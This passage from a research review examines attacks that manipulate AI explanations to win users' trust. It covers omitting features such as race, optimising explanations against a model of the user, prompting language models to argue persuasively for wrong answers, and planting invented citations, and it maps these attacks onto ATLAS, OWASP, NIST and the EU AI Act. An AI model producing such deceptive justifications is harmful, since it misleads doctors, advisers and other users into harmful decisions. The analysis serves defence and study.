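This formula doesn't require *E* to reach its predictions in the same way as *B*. If everyone in one postcode belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the next postcode belongs to another, a model that uses ethnicity and an explanation that uses postcode will agree about every person. Fidelity is then 100%, even though the explanation never mentions ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen when two features are perfectly correlated. They also show that a weaker correlation is enough if a model without the forbidden features can closely reproduce the original's predictions.

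To write the explanations, the researchers adapted MUSE, a program that searches for short sets of rules that closely match a model's predictions. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a forbidden feature and added a bonus to a rule set's score for each desired feature it included. By varying these settings, they produced three explanations of the same model. Each of 41 students then saw either one of these explanations or the model's real rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

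| What the student saw | Race and gender included? | Jail terms and missed court dates included? | Fidelity | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the desired features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

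Hiding race and gender accounted for most of the difference, and the reasons students gave for their answers fit this. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still approved the model.

Each row covers only about ten people. The 9.1% is probably one student out of 11. If one more student had accepted the real rules, the paper's headline figure, a 9.8-fold rise in trust, would have roughly halved. The rise from 70% to 88% could also be due to chance. But one or two people could not account for the gap between about 10% and at least 70%.

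The students who took the test had also chosen the features, so the explanations suited their audience unusually well. This probably matters little, since an attacker could guess without a survey that lawyers would object to the use of race in a bail decision. Six other students could use MUSE to question the model, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

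The students, like the regulators in Slack and colleagues' study, were judging a whole model rather than a single wrong answer. Fan and colleagues argue that this kind of manipulation relies on fixed feature-attribution templates and does not carry over to the free prose of language models. But the explanations shown to the students were sets of rules, and the basic idea carries over easily. An explanation of option A could mention the investment client's age and steady income and leave out that the client cannot afford a loss.

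### Searching for the explanation that sways the user

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to work out for themselves what would persuade their readers. Li and Yin (2024) automated this step in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They trained a small neural network to predict what a person will decide, then used it to test possible explanations before showing any to people.

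The network estimates the probability of each decision *y<sub>h</sub>* from the task *x*, the AI's answer *ŷ* and the explanation *e*:

$$P_w(y_h \mid x,\ \hat{y},\ e,\ x \odot e)$$

Here *e* is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score. The last term multiplies each feature by its score, because people may pay more attention to features the explanation highlights. The weights *w* come from records of real decisions by people who saw LIME scores, SHAP scores or randomly altered versions of them.

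The attacker picks a target decision *t* and looks for the scores *e′* that make it most likely:

$$\min_{e'}\ -\log P_w(t \mid x, \hat{y}, e') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = \hat{y}$$

The quantity on the left gets smaller as the predicted probability of the target decision rises. The condition on the right stops the explanation from openly contradicting the AI. All the tasks have two answers, coded +1 and −1. If the AI answers +1, the scores must add up to a positive number. The program starts with random scores and adjusts them in small steps, up to 100 times. Li and Yin averaged the results of five searches.

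This condition is very loose. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and the attacker wants the user to disagree. The attacker could give her occupation a score of −0.6, her education −0.5 and each of the other five features +0.25. The total is +0.15, so the explanation still counts as supporting the AI, but a reader would probably notice the two large negative scores first. The condition also may not always have held. The program enforces it with a penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 when the total has the wrong sign, which gives no direction to a search that follows slopes.

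The attacker needs only the AI model's answer, not access to the model itself. Apart from the sign of their total, the final scores therefore have no connection to how the model reached that answer.

Li and Yin tested the method on four tasks. In each, the attacker tried to make people's decisions unfair to one group. Every participant made 15 decisions.

| Question | Decision the attacker wanted | AI accuracy | People who supplied training data | Accuracy of the user model | People tested with manipulated / SHAP / LIME scores |
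|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Yes for men, no for women | 76% | 78 | 74% | 82 / 86 / 65 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones | 62% | 80 | 79% | 92 / 89 / 71 |
| Is this text biased? | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if Republican | 79% | 72 | 65% | 71 / 60 / 59 |
| Is this text toxic? | Yes if it targets white people, no if Black people | 86% | 42 | 76% | 65 / 88 / 85 |

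The accuracy of the user model is hard to judge from these figures. If people accept the AI's answer most of the time, a model that always predicts acceptance would also be quite accurate.

The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between the two groups in false positives, where participants wrongly answered yes, and separately as the gap in false negatives, where they wrongly answered no. Participants who saw manipulated scores had a significantly larger gap in false positives than those who saw SHAP or LIME scores on the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05), with weaker evidence for this on the toxicity task (p < 0.1). On the bias task, the significant effect was in false negatives (p < 0.01).

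The attack had a clear effect on one of the two measures in three of the four tasks, and a doubtful effect in the fourth. If the attack did nothing, eight tests would produce an average of 0.4 p-values below 0.05, so three are unlikely to be luck. But such uneven results do not fit well with Li and Yin's conclusion that manipulated explanations can "easily" influence people.

Participants did not seem to notice anything unusual. They rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the real ones, and ratings were also similar for trust, satisfaction, ease of understanding and how well the explanations matched participants' own reasoning. This evidence is limited because each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they could not compare the two, and the survey asked for these ratings rather than whether anything looked wrong.

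This attacker has a different goal from the one in Fan and colleagues' threat model. The target *t* depended on a person's sex or race, or on the politics or victim of a text, regardless of the AI's answer *ŷ*. Some of the manipulated explanations therefore pushed people to accept wrong answers, and others to reject correct ones. An attacker who only wants users to accept the AI's answer can use the same method by setting *t* equal to *ŷ*.

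A well-meaning operator could also use this method. In a second experiment, Li and Yin used a target that combined the AI's answer with people's independent judgement, which tends to be more accurate than either alone. Explanations tuned towards this target made people's decisions significantly more accurate on every task except toxicity, where people already got more than 80% right. These explanations were no more faithful to the AI model than the hostile ones.

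The idea of practising on a simulated person is older. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a network on the choices of 484 people in a game where players repeatedly pick the left or right square and sometimes get a reward. A second program then practised against this network to learn when to place rewards so that players would favour one side. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it could not simply reward one side more often.

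The program learned to place rewards on the favoured side when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them. When 157 new people played, they chose the favoured side 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might suggest 50%. Simulated players chose it 76.4% of the time, so the effect was weaker on real people. The game involved no explanations, but Li and Yin's method has the same limitation, because it can only exploit habits that the simulated user shares with real people.

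### Telling a language model to argue for the answer

An attacker can ask a language model for a persuasive argument instead of searching for one. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and a wrong answer, and told them to convince the audience that the answer was definitely correct. For everyday questions, they also told the models not to acknowledge that any other option was possible. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, all far weaker than the models of 2026.

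They used 500 everyday multiple-choice questions and picked a "second-best" answer for each, only slightly worse than the correct one. In one example, the question is what the government sometimes has too much of, and the options are Canada, trouble, city, control and water. The model had to defend "trouble". The intended answer is presumably "control", but plenty of people would accept "trouble" without any explanation.

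Crowd workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was before and after they read the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 |

All three increases were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but only GPT-4's was large enough to matter much, and even that increase is hard to interpret. Workers gave the "before" ratings without having seen an explanation, so these ratings should hardly depend on which model would write it. Yet they range from 2.96 to 3.74, a wider gap than any of the changes. After reading the explanations, workers found the answers GPT-4 had argued for the least convincing of the three. GPT-4 may have been the most persuasive model, or its raters may have started out more sceptical,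 so their ratings had more room to rise. Ajwani and colleagues also report poor agreement among the workers.

The researchers had three other language models rate the same answers. On the everyday questions, Vicuna's mean rating rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral's hardly changed. These ratings add little evidence, because they did not correlate significantly with the human ones and because, for each rating model, the published table lists exactly the same "after" score for all three writers' explanations. Three different sets of texts would be very unlikely to produce identical averages, so either the table contains an error or the ratings depended little on the explanations' content.

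Ajwani and colleagues listed ten persuasion strategies and used GPT-4 Turbo to look for them in the explanations that models wrote for wrong answers. On everyday questions, it found selective evidence in 67% to 79% of explanations, depending on the model that wrote them, a favourable comparison with the other options in 79% to 90%, and exaggerated confidence in 38% to 65%. Appeals to authority were rare, at 5% or less.

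*Reframing* means replacing the question with one that suits the answer better. It was most common in a second set of tasks, where it appeared in more than 90% of explanations. The question in these tasks is whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second describes only two boys throwing pebbles into water. The second clearly follows from the first, but GPT-4 had to defend "neutral". It wrote that the second sentence leaves out the boys' clothes and the path. This is true, but it answers whether the second sentence is a complete summary of the first, not whether it follows from it.

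The remark about the clothes and the path contains nothing false. Crowd workers rated the factual correctness of GPT-4's explanations for wrong answers to the everyday questions at an average of 4.68 out of 5.

Ajwani and colleagues expect models to use these strategies for correct answers too, but did not measure how often, so the percentages don't show that the strategies are specific to wrong answers. The confident tone may come partly from the researchers' prompt, which contained the words "definitely correct". They also did not test which strategies changed readers' minds.

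The researchers tried to test whether the models were reasoning their way to a defence of the wrong answer. As a proxy, they described a diagram of branching paths in text and asked the models for a route to a different endpoint. When the points had random labels, every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed completely, and GPT-4 failed on nearly half of the diagrams with six branches. The researchers infer that the models persuaded more through wording than through logic. This is a plausible reading of the pebble example, but the task only loosely resembles constructing an argument, and results from these models are weak evidence about newer ones.

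The attacker also has little trouble getting a model to cooperate. Ajwani and colleagues found that safeguards against requests to justify a wrong answer were very weak, if they existed at all. They think this is because a model needs the same skills, such as leaving out minor facts and rephrasing a problem, to give honest explanations.

### Choosing from a menu of framings

Fan and colleagues give the attacker finer control. Instead of letting the model choose how to persuade, they describe each explanation by four settings:

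$$s = (r, v, c, p)$$

The reasoning mode *r* is the structure of the argument, and the evidence type *v* is what supports it. The communication style *c* is the tone, and the presentation format *p* determines whether the explanation uses visual aids. These have seven, three, three and two options respectively, which gives 126 combinations. The table applies each option to the recommendation of investment A, with wording adapted from the paper's examples.

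| Setting | Option | How the recommendation of A might read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | Counterfactual | If the client tolerated less risk, the model would have chosen bond fund B. |
| | Feature attribution | A follows from the client's age, stable income and long-term goals. |
| | Analogy and example | A is like a mixed basket that spreads risk over many sectors. |
| | Procedural reasoning | The model looked at the client's goals, then at their appetite for risk, and arrived at A. |
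| | Uncertainty-awareness | Recent market swings leave only 65% confidence in A. |
| | Reframing | Look past short-term dips and consider how A builds wealth over time. |
| | Plain rationale (baseline) | The model predicts that A is best. |
| Evidence type | Citation and statistics | A finance journal reports better returns for the risk from such portfolios. |
| | Equation and proof | A has the better Sharpe ratio. |
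| | Internal conceptual (baseline) | The model learned from patterns in past data. |
| Communication style | Sycophantic | Great question! You're right to consider A. |
| | Emotional and empathetic | Investing can feel overwhelming, so here is why A is a secure choice. |
| | Neutral (baseline) | Based on the input data, the model predicts A. |
| Presentation format | Visual emphasis | A chart shows A ahead of similar funds. |
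| | Plain verbal (baseline) | The answer is A. |

An explanation combines one option from each setting. For example, reframing, an equation, an empathetic tone and plain text might produce: "It's natural to worry about a bad year, but your goal is decades away. Option A has the better Sharpe ratio, so it pays you more for each unit of risk."

The Sharpe ratio is a standard measure in finance. It divides a fund's return, minus what a risk-free investment would pay, by the fund's volatility:

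$$S = \frac{R_p - R_f}{\sigma_p}$$

Suppose A returns 10% a year on average with a volatility of 16%, B returns 4% with a volatility of 5%, and a risk-free investment pays 2%. A's ratio is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, so the claim in the explanation is correct. But in a bad year, two standard deviations below average, A loses 22% and B loses 6%. A client who cannot afford to risk a 22% loss should still choose B.

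The counterfactual version, that the model would have chosen B for someone who tolerated less risk, falsely implies that this client tolerates a good deal of it. But it also mentions the fact that makes A wrong, so an attentive adviser might catch the mistake. Admitting to only 65% confidence could also expose the mistake, though some readers may take the admission as a sign of honesty.

None of these techniques is dishonest in itself, since a good adviser also uses analogies, cites research and reassures nervous clients. Some combinations are inconsistent, such as flattery that calls A "definitely the best choice" alongside an admission of 65% confidence.

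Fan and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.3 the answer to justify, along with definitions and examples of the chosen options, and it wrote explanations of two to five sentences. Smaller models then voted on whether each explanation followed its settings, and a language model rated how trustworthy the explanation seemed on a scale of 1 to 7. After a manual review, the researchers discarded the explanations with the lowest ratings and those with hallucinations (made-up claims). Participants therefore saw the more convincing explanations. An attacker could filter in the same way, but one who rewrites explanations live would have less time and no manual review.

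Citations are prominent in this menu, but the models in Ajwani and colleagues' study rarely appealed to authority when they could choose their own strategies. An attacker who specifies the framing can therefore get kinds of persuasion that a general instruction to be convincing might not produce.

### What the attacker has to know about the user

| Method | Knowledge of the user | Access to the AI model |
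|---|---|---|
| Omission | Which reasons users would object to or expect | Its predictions on many cases |
| Search with a simulated user | Records of past decisions and the explanations shown with them | Its answer to the task |
| Instructed language model | None | Its answer to the task |
| Menu of framings | None, though it helps to know which framings similar people trust | Its answer to the task |

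Li and Yin needed only 630 to 1,200 decisions per task, from 42 to 80 people who made 15 decisions each. A busy product could log that many in a day, and its operator would already have them. An attacker who rewrites text on its way to the screen would see the explanations, but would also need to see which answers users accepted. Even then, the records would cover only one task and one kind of user. Li and Yin recruited their participants online, and a model of those participants' habits might not predict well how doctors read an explanation.

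Instructing a language model to write the explanation takes the least preparation, so it suits an attacker who has one chance to plant text in a document and knows nothing about its readers. However, all readers get much the same argument, whether or not they know the field.

An attacker could combine the methods by training a simulated user on decisions made under different framings, then picking the best framing for each person and task. None of the four studies tried this. It would take much more data, because Li and Yin's largest training set, spread over 126 framings, would provide fewer than ten decisions per framing.

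## How do security frameworks and laws classify these threats?

None of the main schemes has a category for adversarial explanation attacks alone. Most include them in a broader category, but some schemes group attacks by how the attacker gets in or what the attacker does, and others by the target or the harm. The idea that someone can deceive a computer's user while the computer works normally is older than language models.

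### Attacks on meaning

On 25 August 2000, a hoax press release announced that Emulex, which sold data storage equipment, was changing its reported earnings from a profit to a loss. Emulex shares plummeted within minutes. The computers that spread the news had worked as they should, and the damage came from what investors believed.

In *Semantic Attacks* (2000), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier treated this hoax as part of a third wave of attacks on networks. The first wave was physical and targeted computers, wires and electronics. The second wave was syntactic and exploited flaws in software, cryptography and network protocols. The third wave is semantic and exploits the way people assign meaning to content. Martin Libicki had already used the same three terms in his 1990s work on information warfare.

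*Cognitive hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2002) opens with the same hoax. Cybenko and colleagues (2004) later defined cognitive hacking as an attack that relies on changing users' perceptions and, as a result, their behaviour. In *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, they contrast it with autonomous attacks, which take place entirely within computers and networks. Unlike an attack that crashes a server, a cognitive attack works only if someone believes the message and acts on it.

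An adversarial explanation attack meets this definition because it fails if the user ignores the attacker's text, even when that text reaches the screen as planned. Unlike the Emulex hoaxer, who had to supply the false claim, this attacker defends one that the model has already made.

### An example to classify

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a urinary infection. A hospital's AI tool recommends the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. The tool made this mistake on its own, but an attacker has edited its prompt template so that it backs every recommendation with a reassuring citation. It cites a nonexistent trial as evidence that the combination is safe. The doctor, who was about to look for another antibiotic, reads the citation and prescribes co-trimoxazole.

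### Grouping by access and method

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes this attacker's method most closely. Its entry on "LLM trusted output components manipulation" covers prompts that alter parts of a response to make it look trustworthy. Those parts include the language, links, suggested next steps, details of retrieved documents and citations.

Citations have their own sub-entry, which covers a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation of material the attacker supplied. The trial in the drug example is an invented citation. The sub-entry would also apply if the attacker had planted a fake article in the hospital's library and the tool had cited it accurately. The doctor would find this harder to catch, because looking up the reference would lead to the article.

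Another ATLAS entry suggests how an attacker could make even an invented reference pass such a check. Language models sometimes make up web addresses, company names or software packages, and an attacker can create the missing item. If the tool cited a web page that didn't exist, an attacker could register the address and publish a fake summary of the trial there. Like the adversarial explanation attack, this one exploits a mistake the attacker didn't cause.

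The ATLAS entry on trusted output is less accurate about why an attacker would do this. ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's immediate purpose, and insidejob's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, an unofficial copy of the entry, lists the purpose as "Defense Evasion". MITRE defines this as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. The entry is about escaping the notice of users, which stretches that definition. In the drug example, using the citation to persuade the doctor is the attack itself, not a way to hide another one, so it would fit better under "Impact", which includes manipulating an organisation's processes while they still appear normal.

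The entry also applies whether the answer is right or wrong. If the tool had recommended a safe antibiotic and supported it with the same kind of invented trial, ATLAS would classify the attack the same way. Fan and colleagues' definition would exclude it, because the doctor would have accepted a correct answer.

MITRE rates the technique as "demonstrated", meaning in research or controlled tests, and rates others as "realized". D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the digital objects involved, such as files or network traffic. Its page *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* lists no such objects yet and includes an invitation to contribute some. Perhaps nobody has added them yet, but a persuasive sentence also doesn't fit easily in a list with files and network traffic.

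The NIST taxonomy divides attacks on generative AI partly by the attacker's access, with separate headings for the supply chain, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. An instruction hidden in the patient's referral letter would be indirect prompt injection. The edited template does not clearly fit any heading, because the attacker is neither the tool's user nor the author of a document the tool used.

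NIST also groups attacks by objective, and the closest one here is an integrity violation. Whether the drug example qualifies depends on the tool's intended task. If the task is only to choose a drug, the tool had failed before the attacker did anything to its answer. If the task includes helping the doctor judge that choice, the attacker has interfered with that help. The broader reading makes more sense, because a hospital has little reason to display explanations that don't help its doctors. Even then, NIST defines the violation by what the system produces, and treats deceived users as a consequence rather than a separate category.

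### Grouping by target

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. In December 2025 it published one covering *agents*, AI systems that can use tools and take actions. The ninth item, ASI09, is "human-agent trust exploitation". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises this risk as attackers exploiting people's excessive trust, through deception, emotional manipulation or "fake explainability", to get them to approve unsafe or fraudulent actions.

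According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, this is the only item on the list that identifies the user's reasoning as the point of attack. The methods it describes include exploiting people's tendencies to treat a personable system as a social companion and to defer to authority. Fan and colleagues' framings include an empathetic tone, which matches the first tendency, and a citation, which matches the second. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists "weaponized explainability" among its examples. All three companies sell security products or services, so they have a commercial reason to make the risk sound urgent, but they agree about what the item covers.

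ASI09 therefore describes the drug example well, provided that the tool is an agent. A tool that prepares the prescription and waits for the doctor to click "approve" probably qualifies, but one that only gives advice before the doctor writes the prescription by hand probably doesn't. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's agent list covers models that act, and a separate list covers models used as components in other software. The same advice could lead the doctor to make the same mistake and harm the patient with either tool.

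ASI09 is also broader than Fan and colleagues' definition, because it includes cases where the attacker chose the dangerous action as well as the argument for it. Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* (2026) classifies attacks on agents through the content they encounter, and it likewise has a class for attacks on the agents' human overseers.

### Grouping by harm

OWASP's list for language model applications has become less focused on the user. An early version had an entry called "Overreliance". According to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the 2025 edition replaced it with "Misinformation". OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* (2025) defines misinformation as false or misleading information that appears credible, and describes overreliance as a related problem that makes the harm worse.

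That OWASP entry covers harm with or without an attacker. In one scenario, attackers find names of software packages that coding assistants tend to invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. In the other, which OWASP notes requires no attacker, a company offers a medical chatbot that isn't accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit.

OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition in August and moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises the new definition, which covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. The drug recommendation is incorrect and the claim about the trial is unsupported. An explanation whose statements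 were all true but which left out the danger of bleeding would be incomplete.

The new edition also drew on incident reports for the first time. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking, and the incident data determined the rest. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap for any entry.

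The category's total counts accidental errors the same as deliberate deception, so it doesn't show that attacks on explanations are common. One example in the 2025 entry is an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed travellers by mistake.

Invicti also says that the 2025 entry was mostly about people who trusted fluent text too much, while the 2026 entry pays more attention to wrong output that causes other software to act. For instance, a model might invent a security flaw and file an urgent report, and an engineer then spends hours looking for the flaw. These problems are serious, but in many of them nobody reads an explanation and decides whether to believe it.

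### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the subject in three articles. Article 5 bans certain kinds of manipulation, Article 14 requires human oversight, and Article 15 requires cybersecurity.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can fall on another person, such as a patient whose doctor was deceived.

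As described, the drug example meets these conditions. The citation is a deliberate deception, the doctor would otherwise have chosen another drug, and serious bleeding is a significant harm. The second point would be difficult to prove because it requires showing what the same doctor would have done without the citation.

It's less clear who has broken the law. Article 5 applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The vendor supplied a system without the deceptive instruction, and the hospital didn't know about the edit. The attacker did make the system deceive people, but it's hard to call someone who broke into a configuration file a user of the tool. Computer crime laws probably fit the attacker better. Article 5 would fit much better if the vendor had written the instruction itself, perhaps because a drug company had paid it to promote certain products.

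Articles 14 and 15 cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A tool that recommends drugs to doctors probably qualifies, because EU law generally treats such software as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The investment assistant in Fan and colleagues' example probably doesn't, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not general investment advice.

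Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, reject it when necessary, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This is the only article that deals directly with the weakness the attacker exploits, but it treats it as a risk of normal use and foreseeable misuse. It doesn't mention an attacker who tries to make the bias worse.

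Article 14 also says that people's ability to interpret a system's output may depend on the interpretation tools available. The explanation is such a tool for the hospital's doctors, so the attacker in this example controls something the law treats as a safeguard. A warning against overreliance would still appear on the screen, directly above an invented trial meant to reassure the doctor.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act's definition of an AI system includes content as an example of an output. An explanation is content, so this general duty should cover an attacker who breaks in and changes how the system generates explanations.

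The article then lists the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. How closely an adversarial explanation attack matches one of these depends on the route the attacker takes.

| Attack named in Article 15 | Could it include an attack on the explanation? |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes, if the attacker adds misleading explanations to the training data |
| Model poisoning | Yes, if the hospital builds its tool on a model that the attacker has altered |
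| Adversarial examples and model evasion | Only if a misleading explanation counts as the model making a "mistake" |
| Confidentiality attacks | No |
| Model flaws | Possibly, but the term is vague |

The list omits edited templates and software that rewrites text on its way to the screen. Measures must "include" those against the named attacks, so the list is probably not complete, and the general duty would still apply. But a provider that treated the list as a checklist could test its data, model and inputs thoroughly and never check whether anyone had changed its explanations.

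### Why the schemes disagree

The table classifies the drug example under each scheme, along with two variations that each change one fact. In one, software between the model and the screen adds the invented trial. In the other, there is no attacker and the model makes up the trial.

| Scheme | Main basis for grouping | Edited template | Software adds the trial | Model invents the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
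| Schneier | Target | Semantic attack | Same | No category |
| Cybenko and colleagues | Target | Cognitive hacking | Same | No category |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Method | Manipulated citations | No exact match, as the attacker uses no prompt | No category |
| NIST | Access and objective | Integrity violation, on a broad reading | Depends on whether the software counts as part of the system | No category |
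| OWASP, agents | Target | ASI09, if the tool acts on approval | Same | No category |
| *AI Agent Traps* | Target | Unclear, since the attacker edits a template rather than planting content | Unclear | No category |
| OWASP, language models | Harm | Misinformation | Same, since the recommendation is still wrong | Same |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Conduct and harm | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside the ban |
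| AI Act, Article 14 | Risk from relying on the system | Automation bias | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Attacks on the system | General duty, but not a named attack | Same, if the attacker exploited a vulnerability | The cybersecurity duty doesn't apply |

If a scheme classifies attacks by method, an attack changes category when the attacker takes a different route, even though the doctor reads the same words. Classifying by target keeps the category the same, but gives an engineer little help in finding the fault. Classifying by harm doesn't separate attacks from accidents, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to prevent both but no help to an investigator who needs to know whether someone broke in.

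The categories can also overlap without contradicting each other. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on AI and other non-human identities, contrasts ASI09 with prompt injection because ASI09 targets the human decision-maker. It does, but prompt injection is a route that an attacker could use to reach that person. If an instruction in the referral letter had caused the tool to cite the invented trial, the incident would be prompt injection by route, manipulated citations by method, ASI09 by target and misinformation by harm. Someone who counted incidents under only one of these headings could easily miss it.

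None of these categories depends on whether the attacker left the answer unchanged, which is central to Fan and colleagues' definition. An incident report could list "invented citation" and "wrong drug" without showing whether one attacker caused both. A hospital would need to know this because removing the attacker's text would not correct a drug recommendation that the model got wrong on its own.

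### Is this a new class of attack?

Fan and colleagues call this attack "a new class of adversarial threat" because it targets the user's thinking instead of the model. They say no earlier work had examined whether an attacker could manipulate judgement through the framing of an explanation alone, without changing the model or its predictions.

The first argument is hard to accept because Cybenko and colleagues had defined cognitive hacking more than twenty years earlier as targeting what users think. The claim about earlier work is also too broad, since Lakkaraju and Bastani, and later Li and Yin, had already influenced people's decisions by changing only the explanation. Neither study used the free prose of language models, so Fan and colleagues can still make the narrower claim to be the first to vary the framing of such prose systematically and treat it as a security problem.

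Another objection is that this threat is simply social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or doing something harmful. Someone could phone the doctor, pretend to be a pharmacist and describe the same invented trial. NHIMG places ASI09 where social engineering, the misuse of AI agents and the abuse of trust overlap.

But the false pharmacist's attack is harder to carry out. The caller has to contact the doctor at the right moment and know that the tool has just made a mistake, and the doctor can ask for a name and call back. With the edited template, the doctor starts the exchange, using software the hospital told staff to use, and checking the sender's identity reveals nothing wrong. The template also works on every case without the attacker present, and the language model writes a new argument for each one.

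Some of these advantages aren't new either. The Emulex hoax also reached many people at once through a source they trusted, but it had no argument tailored to each reader and no genuine mistake to attach one to. These differences justify a separate name, but the attack is a new form of cognitive hacking, not a new class of threat.

The label also affects who has to deal with the problem. A hospital that classifies the drug example as social engineering will probably send its doctors on a training course, which leaves in place the instruction that is producing invented trials for every patient. A hospital that treats it as a security fault in the tool will ask whoever maintains the prompt template to find and remove that instruction.

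## Why do people accept a wrong answer that is well explained?

The doctor in the drug example was about to look for another antibiotic, but decided not to after reading about a trial that never took place. Perhaps the citation looked respectable and the doctor gave it no further thought. The doctor may also have considered checking it but decided that finding the trial would take too long. Or perhaps nothing on the screen could have shown whether the drug was safe. Researchers have developed each possibility into a general account of why people accept wrong answers, and the accounts differ on when an attack on an explanation should work.

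### Reacting to surface cues

The *elaboration likelihood model*, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people weigh the merits of the argument. On the peripheral route, they respond to a simple cue, such as an attractive source. The route a person takes depends on their motivation and ability, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

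Suppose an investment adviser reads that a finance journal reports good returns for the risk. On the central route, the adviser asks whether this matters for a client who can't afford a loss, while on the peripheral route the adviser accepts the claim because the journal is respected. Fan and colleagues draw on this theory for their set of framings, and treat tone, confidence and the framing of evidence as peripheral cues.

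The theory predicts that a respectable-looking explanation will work best on people who are hurried, bored or lack the knowledge to judge it. People who are able and willing to think it through should respond more to the quality of the argument. Opinions formed in this second way, called the central route, also tend to last longer. But the tendency of other opinions to fade sooner offers little protection here, because an attacker only needs the adviser to stay convinced until the trade goes through.

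A field experiment suggests that even an empty reason can persuade. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, some a real reason, and others a "placebic" reason, which has the form of a reason but no content. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

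| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. This roughly fits the two-route theory, since people have more motivation to think when a request demands more of them. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to serious decisions, because moving a client's savings into option A is much more like the large favour.

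The small-favour result rests on only 15 people per group. Fourteen agreed when given the empty reason, and nine agreed when given no reason. Langer and colleagues reported a significant difference (p < 0.05), but their test compared the no-reason group with the other two groups combined. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, combines the small and large favours and gets 50% agreement with the empty reason and 37.5% without it. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. Combining the favours is a little harsh, because Langer and colleagues had predicted an effect only for small ones. However, one of their two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

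*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports three more studies at copying machines. Two of them, with 42 and 96 people, tested Langer's requests again, and neither reproduced the original finding. People also paid attention to the reason itself, agreeing more often when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick than when the experimenter said they didn't want to wait.

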